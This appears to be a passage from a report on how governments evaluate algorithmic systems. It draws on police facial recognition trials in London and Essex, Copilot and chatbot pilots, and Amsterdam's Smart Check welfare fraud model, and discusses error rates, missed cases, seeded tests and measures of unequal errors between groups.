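London's Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six, which the University of Essex researchers observed from the control rooms while officers decided whether to act on each match. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the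 system had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Eight of 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. Nobody checked the identities of 20 other people, 16 whom officers dismissed and four they lost, so the share of matches that were wrong is unknown. The Metropolitan Police instead counted errors per face scanned. Over all ten deployments, the cameras scanned roughly 18,260 faces, and officers spoke to 27 people, 17 of whom had been misidentified.

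| What counts as an error | Errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person stopped (six deployments) | 14 | 22 people stopped | 64% |
| Wrong stop or dismissed match (six deployments) | 30 | 42 matches | 71% |
| Any match not verified as correct (six deployments) | 34 | 42 matches | 81% |
| Wrong person stopped (all ten deployments) | 17 | 18,260 faces | 0.09% |

All four rates are arithmetically correct. The first describes the people who were stopped. An officer deciding how much to trust a match needs something like the second or third. The last describes the risk to a passer-by and helps estimate how many people an expansion would affect. At 0.09%, scanning three million faces would lead to about 2,800 wrong stops. When the force scanned that many in 2024–25, it had ten false alerts, so the rate per face shows a very large improvement since the trials.

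However, the error rate per face is nearly useless for judging whether the system worked. Suppose officers had ignored the cameras, picked 27 passers-by at random and been wrong about all of them. Their error rate would have been 27 in 18,260, or 0.15%, which could be reported as 99.85% accuracy. The cameras did far better, with ten correct stops out of 27, but their error rate per face was 0.09%, and the difference looks trivial. The base rate is so low that almost any method that stops few people will have a low error rate per face.

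By the trial's technical measure, a correct match was a success even if it led to a stop that should not have happened. Fussey and Murray found that officers compiled the watchlists by hand from several databases, some of them out of date. The system occasionally flagged people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for more minor matters that probably would not have put them on the list.

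### What the facial recognition trials left out

The force wanted to learn from the trials whether the software could recognise faces in a crowd and whether this would help the police. Fussey and Murray found that the method concentrated on the software and lacked a clear research plan for judging its usefulness to policing. The force's assessment of whether the trials were proportionate also did not adequately consider people the system scanned who were not on the list, or people it wrongly identified.

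In a 2025 study, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared the London police trials of facial recognition with others in South Wales, Berlin and Nice. According to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, they found that the trials had not demonstrated clear benefits and often did not adequately comply with legal and ethical obligations. The trials took place between 2016 and 2020, so the study's findings on accuracy don't describe current software, but its criticisms of the trial designs don't depend on the software's age.

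The trials in Berlin and Nice measured facial recognition, which is only one step in finding a wanted person and stopping them lawfully. In Berlin, the federal police recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and gave them transmitters that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the researchers could count how often the software recognised a volunteer and how often it missed one. The trial in Nice also used volunteers, but only eight submitted photographs for one of its tests. The city still declared the trial a success.

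The London and South Wales trials searched for people who were actually wanted by the police, so they could have measured the benefit to policing, but they didn't do so systematically. The South Wales force wanted to know whether the cameras helped to prevent crime, but the Cardiff University researchers who evaluated its trials could not quantify any effect. Neither force could count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. The most basic missing figure was how many wanted people the same officers would have found in the same hours without the cameras. According to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, the study also found that nobody in any of the four places had assessed the full range of the technology's effects on the people and organisations involved.

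The ten London deployments led to nine arrests, most of them after the force expanded the watchlist from around 250 people to more than 2,000. A longer list produces more arrests even if the software doesn't improve, but it also makes each passer-by more likely to resemble someone on it. A force that judges a trial by arrests will therefore tend to favour longer lists, even if they lead to more wrong stops.

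Police still present pilots this way. The IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* reported that the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon in October 2025 and announced more than 100 arrests in three months. The total doesn't show how many of those arrests would have happened without the cameras, or how many innocent people officers stopped, though the arrests may well have been worth making.

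### Office assistants and the people who use them

Evaluators of general office software have less reason to measure harm to the public, since most errors end up in an email or a slide. Their evaluations are still relevant because the software also summarises documents, as the asylum tool does, and departments have published several.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of Microsoft's assistant from October to December 2024, for which the department distributed 1,000 licences. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. The main evidence was a one-week diary, which 32% of participants returned. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, and how accurate the output was.

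Satisfaction was 72% in the Business and Trade pilot, which would have looked more successful if the evaluators had measured nothing else. They also measured time savings, and if a participant discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, they counted the time spent as a loss. They found small savings on most kinds of task but no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. By contrast, the Government Digital Service reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day in its cross-government Copilot trial, which collected usage data, a user survey, feedback forms and views from five focus groups.

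The evaluation was less thorough about accuracy. Participants rated it themselves, and some reported hallucinations (statements the model had made up). These reports include only the hallucinations that participants noticed, and the evaluation found that users checked outputs inconsistently. To address the bias in self-reports, researchers also observed staff doing set tasks, six of them with Copilot and five without. A sample that small can reveal common problems, but it is far too small to estimate an error rate.

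The evaluators also tested whether the people who returned diaries were typical. The proportion of volunteers differed from what was expected, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly from that of the randomly selected staff, so the evaluators left the results unweighted. They ran no such test on accuracy, although equally satisfied users might differ widely in how much of the output they check. Chivite-Matthews and colleagues had said during the evaluation that the department wanted to learn for whom the risks and benefits were most noticeable, but it compared only groups of staff.

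The department also trialled Redbox, a language model tool it had developed itself, from December 2024 to March 2025. The summary accompanying the Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) describes an evaluation of benefits, challenges and staff attitudes, and does not list a test of accuracy among its aims. The report came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then, staff had been using a successor, DBT Assist, since at least February, according to the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). DBT Assist replaced the blank chat window with tools for particular jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers.

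Users' reports may be enough to evaluate software that drafts emails, because the person who asked for the email usually knows what it should contain. When software summarises long documents that the user hasn't read, someone has to compare the summaries with their sources, as the Home Office's specialists did. At 72 minutes per transcript, one person would need about ten working weeks to check 300 summaries, which would be enough to measure a 9% error rate to within about three percentage points.

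## Errors that live operation does not reveal

Some errors leave no trace in the records officials keep while a system is running. A fraud model gives an incorrect claim a low score, so nobody opens the file. A chatbot gives a wrong answer to someone who doesn't know the right one, so the error goes unreported. A caseworker refuses an asylum claim, and a judge overturns the refusal a year later, after the evaluation has ended. A larger pilot doesn't help, because the evaluator still doesn't learn which cases went wrong.

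### When officials check only what the system flags

An agency that investigates only flagged claims does not find out which of the other claims are incorrect. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system selects which cases get a "label", the correct answer for a case. The table below compares the hypothetical benefit program with 1,000 claims to a second version in which the score misses many more incorrect claims.

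| | Few misses | Many misses | Does the agency know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, incorrect | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Flagged, correct | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Not flagged, incorrect | 10 | 110 | No |
| Not flagged, correct | 855 | 755 | No |
| Share of incorrect claims found | 80% | 27% | No |

In both versions, the agency's records show 135 investigations and 40 incorrect claims. The agency could use the score for ten years without learning whether it catches four-fifths of incorrect claims or about a quarter. If the agency then retrains the score on its investigations, the training data will not include the incorrect claims the old version missed, so the new version may keep missing such claims.

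Missed claims can also make a system unfair. If a score flags most of the incorrect claims from one group but few from another, the first group bears most of the penalties for the same conduct.

### Live facial recognition in Essex

Essex Police, which covers a county east of London, tried live facial recognition in 2023 and has used it regularly since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces scanned, 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests by February 2026. Stephen Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments.

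Almost 99% of the alerts were correct, but, as in the London and South Wales trials, nobody could count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. According to the November minutes of the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, the force said it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed because the system deletes any face that doesn't match within 0.4 seconds. Deletion protects the privacy of passers-by but also removes the evidence of misses.

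Even the number of faces is uncertain. On its website, Essex Police gives "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments and four false alerts. That is almost certainly too low, since the force had already made 383,356 match attempts by February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. The larger total may be too high, because it implies more than 55,000 faces in each later deployment, whereas recent deployments have averaged about 16,000. The cameras may count some people several times.

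The force once found evidence that its live system had missed people on the watchlist. On 19 October 2024, in Southend, the system produced five alerts, one of them false. Officers investigating the false alert replayed the day's CCTV footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40 (the software scores each match from 1 to 100). The replay produced the same five alerts and four more, apparently of people on the watchlist, although the visual comparison wasn't conclusive. If all four were genuine, the live system had found four wanted people and missed at least four. After the replay, the force kept the live threshold at 55.

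| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Proof of concept, with the first deployment in October |
| July 2024 | Two days of acceptance tests, using police officers as subjects |
| August 2024 | Regular live use begins |
| February 2025 | University of Cambridge researchers test the system with actors |
| May 2025 | The National Physical Laboratory tests the software |
| 26 August 2025 | The force pauses deployments |
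| November 2025 | The data protection regulator audits the force |
| March 2026 | The force publishes both studies, and the pause becomes public |
| April 2026 | Live use resumes at the same threshold |

The independent tests came after the decision to go live. The acceptance tests had recorded no false matches at a threshold of 45, and Essex Police chose 55 as a further precaution. The force relied at first on the supplier's figures as evidence of fairness. In May 2025 experts criticised an earlier equality assessment for using tests of different software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

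### Two tests with known faces

A seeded test puts cases with known correct answers through a system to count its errors, including its misses. For face matching, testers photograph recruits, add the photos to a watchlist, and send the recruits past the cameras a known number of times. Any pass without an alert is a miss. To count false matches, the testers run the system again without the recruits' photos and see who still triggers an alert.

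In the Cambridge test, 188 paid actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in live use. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that, at the force's threshold, the system identified 50.7% of the people it should have. The system identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would identify about ten more of the Black people than of the white people.

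False matches were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with about a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge researchers thought this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If exactly a quarter of the participants were Black, four or more of the six would be Black by chance about 4% of the time. This suggests racial bias, but six people are too few to establish it.

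The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) produced a much higher figure. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on video from 2022, when 401 recruits each walked about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At threshold 55, the software identified 89% of them.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
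|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 188 | 401 |
| Setting | Live police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recorded video, London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Identified most often | Men and Black participants | Black men (94%) |
| Significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No |

The force's records are consistent with either rate, but the two rates imply very different numbers of missed people. Given 350 correct alerts in live operation, the system missed about 43 wanted people if it identifies 89% of those who pass, and about 340 if it identifies 51%.

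The test conditions probably explain much of the gap. The laboratory's reference photos were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day as the video. Every filming day was bright and sunny, and the testers told recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the identification rate varied from 84% to 93% between filming days. The Cambridge researchers tested the force's own equipment on an English street in February. Real watchlist photos can be years old, and wanted people may avoid the cameras, so the true identification rate could be lower than either study found.

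The studies' results on ethnicity differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The laboratory's software identified 90.8% of Black recruits and 87.6% of white recruits. The 95% interval for that difference runs from one point higher for white recruits to about seven points higher for Black recruits. The measured difference is therefore in the same direction in both studies. The largest difference was among men, where the software missed 13.5% of passes by white men and 5.7% of passes by Black men. The published averages and standard errors imply that this difference would be significant if tested on its own (*p* of about 0.002), even after a standard correction for the 15 possible pairings of the six groups. The laboratory instead tested all six groups together, which gave *p* = 0.15. It also pointed out that more Black recruits attended on the day with the best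 identification rate, so the filming conditions explain part of the difference.

The laboratory had very little data on false matches. At threshold 55 there were seven false alerts, involving three people. The group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. The laboratory said there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups, but it counted the lack of a significant difference as equitable under its criteria. With the threshold at 40 and a watchlist of 180,000, the software falsely matched Black women on 10% of passes and white women on 0.2%. The test does not show that this disparity disappears at 55.

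The risk of a false match at a threshold of 55 is small for everyone. False matches become rarer as the watchlist gets shorter, and the force's lists average about 2,000 images. At that threshold, the rate for Black women, scaled to a list of 1,800, is about one in 12,000. National police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000.

### Why the force paused and what it concluded

Sources differ on why Essex Police paused live facial recognition. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025 in one passage, but lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study in another. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* also says the force paused after receiving that study. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* says the pause was for an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the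 data protection regulator. But the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force paused before the audit. If that is correct, the audit can't have been the reason.

The false alerts probably prompted the force to stop, since the third came that same day. The Cambridge findings help explain why the pause lasted seven months. During the pause, the force asked the supplier to improve the software, consulted the Data Ethics Committee and received the laboratory's results. The committee advised the force not to ignore either study, and to ask both teams to work out together why their results differed.

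The seeded tests revealed misses that live use could not, but the laboratory's test did not include a kind of false match that occurred in live use. In the third false alert, the system matched a passer-by to a side-on photo of a missing child with a score of 75, far above the threshold. The laboratory had seen no false alert above 61, even with a watchlist of 180,000, but its photos all showed people facing the camera.

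The force concluded that 55 was a fair setting. It argued that false identification had been the main national concern about the technology, that both studies found it very rare, and that the laboratory found no significant bias at 55. It also said that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge comment on the four out of six.

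The force also reviewed its earlier deployments and found no disparity in what happened after an alert. The review is useful evidence about how officers treated people, but it has the selective labels problem because it covered only people who had triggered an alert. It could not reveal a bias in who failed to trigger one. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it can't calculate what share of each ethnic group on them the cameras find.

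It is debatable whether being correctly identified more often counts as a harm. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, pointed out that an offender passing these cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black. Someone who thinks wanted people should be caught may see the problem as the system identifying too few white offenders. But the police also use the cameras to look for missing people at risk, and a system that recognises women less often is less likely to find a missing woman than a missing man.

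Lowering the threshold would reduce misses, and the Cambridge researchers suggested doing so. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised that the force could lower it to 51, but that identifying 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alerts. The 0.23% seems to come from the laboratory's results for 180,000 images. With the force's own list of about 2,000, the change would add about one false alert per 39,000 people, which makes a lower threshold look more worthwhile. But the laboratory's results at lower thresholds suggest that the extra alerts would mainly affect Black people.

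Since resuming, the force has scanned another 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported by Biometric Update. However, the force's own log records one "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no incorrect alerts, which could be a mistaken stop or a clerical error. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) reported 162 arrests from August 2024 to the end of May 2026. These figures are good evidence that false alerts remain rare, but they don't show whether the system still misses half the people it is looking for, or whether the supplier's changes narrowed the gap between groups. Another day of testing with actors would show whether the system still misses that many people, and could begin to show whether the gap has narrowed.

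### Asking chatbots questions with known answers

Police officers discover a false match when they check the person's identity, but someone who asks a government chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit may never learn that the answer was wrong. They might not apply as a result, and the agency's records would show a short, apparently successful conversation.

A seeded test for a chatbot needs a list of questions and answers that specialists have agreed on, based on official guidance. Testers word the questions as members of the public would. They ask each one several times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They also include questions the chatbot should refuse to answer. Specialists then check the replies for omissions and false statements.

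New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise business owners. Colin Lecher, a reporter at The Markup, asked it questions whose answers he could check against the law, and published the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both answers were wrong, and a business owner who trusted them could have harmed workers or tenants who never used the chatbot. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would shut it down.

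Reporters look for questions likely to cause trouble, so this kind of test can prove that serious errors exist, but it can't measure how common they are. The Auditor General of Canada asked the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions for a 2025 audit of the agency's contact centres, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are enough to show that something is wrong, but they give a very weak estimate of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 4% to 78%. A useful estimate would take a few hundred questions.

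The Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users found the answers from an early version of GOV.UK Chat, which draws on the British government's website, useful. It also acknowledged that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site. It would have had little reason to report this accuracy problem if it had relied only on users' opinions.

A question list can also miss errors, because its writers may leave out unusual circumstances, such as those of a claimant who has just moved from abroad. These are often the cases where the rules are hardest and a mistake does the most harm. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing questions from real enquiries and adding more from groups that seldom use the service. They also have to keep part of the list secret, because a supplier who knows the questions can tune the chatbot to answer them.

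### Checking some cases at random

Seeded tests are harder to arrange for fraud scores because an agency can't be sure that the incorrect claims it invents resemble the real ones it has missed. It can instead use a random control group, a set of cases picked by chance that investigators check in the same way as flagged cases.

In the hypothetical benefit program, suppose the agency investigates 100 of the 865 unflagged claims, picked at random. Investigators should find about one incorrect claim if the score misses few, and about 13 if it misses many. One hundred checks are therefore enough to distinguish the two versions of the program, whose records were identical before the checks. They are too few to measure a low rate of missed claims precisely, since even if ten of the 865 claims are incorrect, there is a 29% chance of finding none.

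A random sample of all claims also shows the base rate, which the agency needs to measure how much the score adds. Without it, an agency could credit the score with problems that checks on randomly chosen claims would also have found. The investigators shouldn't know which cases the score flagged, because they may search harder when they expect to find something. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a random control group for its model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances.

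Random checks burden the people selected. In the version with few misses, about 99 of the 100 checks would involve a claimant who had done nothing wrong and whom the score had not flagged. Some would have to find old bank statements or attend an interview, and a few might give up a payment they were entitled to. If the agency suspends payments during a check, checking a random control group would cause the harm that the pilot is supposed to detect.

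The number of checks needed depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the caseload. If the program grew to a million claims with the same proportions, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged claims would estimate the number missed at between about 7,000 and 13,000. The agency would be checking one in 290 of the people it would otherwise have left alone, when the score would already have flagged 95,000 honest claimants. It can limit the burden further by checking the records it already holds first, while payments continue, and by closing each check by a fixed date.

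Some claimants may still reasonably object to being investigated without any grounds for suspicion. But most people flagged by this score are honest too, and the agency has only a statistical reason to investigate them. In other settings, random checks would be too intrusive. Few people would accept police stopping passers-by at random to find out whether the cameras had missed anyone, or social workers inspecting randomly chosen families. Using actors is a much better way to test the cameras. For child protection, evaluators may have to track what later happens to the children the system did not flag.

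### Harms that appear after the pilot

Each phase of the Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries lasted about eight weeks, while appeals took nearly 50 weeks. If a caseworker refused a claim on the first day of the pilot, in May 2024, and the applicant appealed immediately, the result would typically have arrived in spring 2025. For a claim refused at the end of the second phase, it would typically have arrived in autumn 2025. An evaluator who collected data only during the pilot could not have used appeals to measure wrong decisions.

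Most of those appeals should have finished by the time the summary tool became operational in April 2026. The department could have compared appeal success rates for cases handled with and without the tool, but the pilot was too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference. Suppose caseworkers refused half the claims and three-quarters of those applicants appealed. That would give about 125 appeals with the tool and 36 without. If roughly half of appeals normally succeed, the success rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

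Appeals are also an imperfect measure of errors. A judge may allow an appeal because of new evidence, even though the original decision was reasonable. Some people with strong cases never appeal, perhaps because they can't find a lawyer, and the refusals they received look correct in the statistics. This is another form of the selective labels problem, in which applicants determine which cases are reviewed.

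Benefit errors can take just as long to appear. A claimant whose payment stops in March may borrow money in April, fall behind on the rent in June and win an appeal in winter. An eight-week evaluation would record only the stopped payment. To include the later events, the department has to record which cases involved the system, keep those records after the pilot ends and set a date for examining the outcomes. It can identify likely errors sooner by having independent specialists decide a sample of the cases again from the full evidence.

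## Measuring unequal errors between groups

Once evaluators know which cases a system got wrong, they can check whether the errors affect some groups more than others. A fraud score with a tolerable overall error rate may still flag honest migrants twice as often as honest citizens. Evaluators can measure errors by group in several ways, however, and the same system can look biased against migrants on one measure and against citizens on another.

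### Four measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose the hypothetical benefit program serves two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 5% of claims are incorrect, and in group B, 20% are. In both groups, as before, the score flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 10% of the correct ones. In the formulas below, TP, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives, and N is the group size.

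| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B, same settings | Group B, fewer flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 13.5% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group | FP ÷ N | 9.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The false positive rate is the probability that an honest claimant will be flagged. Investigators can use the share of flags that are wrong to judge how far to trust a flag. If the settings are the same for everyone, group B can object that officials look at nearly twice as many of its members as of group A's, and group A can object that most flags on its members are wrong.

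In the last column, the agency tries to make the groups equal by flagging only 40 of group B's 200 incorrect claims and 95 of its 800 correct ones. Three of the measures now match group A's, but the false positive rate no longer does. The agency also flags only 20% of the incorrect claims in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

No better setting would make all four equal. If *b* is the base rate, correct claims make up 1 − *b* of the group, so

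wrongly flagged share of the group = false positive rate × (1 − *b*)

When two groups have the same false positive rate but different base rates, the shares wrongly flagged must differ unless the false positive rate is zero. If the base rates are 5% in group A and 20% in group B, a perfectly accurate score would flag 5% of group A and 20% of group B, so the shares flagged would differ even with no errors.

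The base rates may be wrong. If officials have investigated group B more often in the past, they will have found more incorrect claims there, whatever the true rates are. Weerts (2026) warns in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that selective checks on a group can distort the picture of that group in this way.

None of the four measures can determine whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Under Dutch law, as Weerts explains, a rule that looks neutral but particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. A court has to judge that in context, and Weerts concludes that no metric can replace that judgment. An evaluator therefore has to choose a measure and justify the choice, preferably before seeing the results.

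### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud score

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model to identify welfare applications that warranted investigation. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

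The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the prejudices of past investigators. The training cases were also unrepresentative. Officials had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

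The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, so that pointless investigations would burden every group equally. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure was mainly about efficiency. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that obtained the model and had the city run tests on the data, published all four measures for the model's original version.

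| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the share of flags that were wrong shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The size of the bias also depends on the measure. The city counted wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in the group, and by that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among honest applicants only, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were honest. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved an investigation, compared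 with 47% of the Dutch ones.

Before using the model on live applications, the city did a shadow run, which tests a system on real cases without letting its output affect any decision. The city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

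The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. Without that comparison, officials might have assumed that the existing process was neutral.

### How reweighting works

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, the group splits evenly, 50 to 50. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants gives the same split. The model is then less likely to treat inputs that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that an applicant is worth investigating.

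In tests on earlier applications, this made the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes this claim, although it lists the model as out of use.

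But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city hadn't examined. Making all the measures equal is mathematically impossible, but a model that makes fewer errors overall can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting tends to produce trade-offs because it moves errors between people without giving the model new information about them.

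Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He said this would be hard to detect. The city's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, had already called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

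### What the live pilot found

The live pilot began in April 2023 according to the city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended in August. Applicants could refuse to have the model process their data, but none did (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*). The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%.

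This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and Lighthouse Reports found that an investigation was about as likely to find a real problem as under the old process.

The training data probably explain the extra flags. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the score is read as a probability, and half of the training cases deserved an investigation, an application at the threshold had a 56% chance of deserving one. Among ordinary applications, of which perhaps 7% deserve an investigation, an application with the same evidence would have only about a 9% chance. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags but wouldn't necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

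The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the people judging the flags may have changed. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application didn't deserve an investigation. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on their applications would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people. The pilot's biases ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which fits this last explanation but doesn't prove it.

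### Could the reversal be chance?

Lighthouse Reports published the city's results for each group, but the totals alone allow a rough check of whether the difference could be due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The 95% interval runs from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 58% more likely, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The result would be statistically significant only if at least three-quarters of the flags were wrong.

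By the same method, if 30% of the applicants were non-Dutch, the difference by nationality would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about 14% of Dutch applicants and 10.4% of non-Dutch ones, or if the gap were wider. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap as substantial, so it may have been significant. But Lighthouse examined eight groupings by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. If these were independent, an unbiased model would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant difference in at least one.

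On these assumptions, the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance, and the reversal by nationality is uncertain. The city similarly called the bias analysis inconclusive in its overview, and it stopped the project because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable, which in statistical terms means setting a margin for an equivalence test.

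The pilot also needed more applications, about 5,400 in total, to reliably detect a 22% difference between women and men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 7,900. The city could have collected those cases in another shadow run, in which the model's mistakes would not have sent any more honest applicants to investigators.

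### What the pilot caught and what it could not compare

Even an inconclusive result was useful, because earlier tests had suggested that the bias was gone. A correction that closes a gap in past data may depend on quirks in those data, and only new cases can show whether it still works. The city had also named fairness as a criterion, recorded nationality and gender, and examined the results by group. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A live pilot in either place could have produced the same reversal without anyone noticing.

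But the live pilot lacked the comparison that had made the shadow run informative. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time. Çapkurt's description of the process helps explain the discrepancy. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application, but caseworkers did not screen a separate group of applications in the old way.

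Without a comparison group, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' past results, and accounts of its performance conflict. The city's overview says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt likewise reports that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found almost no improvement. These accounts may use different baselines, and a comparison group would have given them a common one.

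Assigning half of the applications to caseworkers at random would have helped only a little. The model would have flagged about 204 applications, and the caseworkers, at their usual rate of 7%, about 55. With so few flags, the city could have reliably detected a difference in the share that were wrong only if it was about 21 percentage points or more. A more efficient design would have been for caseworkers to screen every application without seeing the model's score, and for the city to investigate every application that either of them flagged. Each application would then have tested both methods, but the city would have had to do more investigations.

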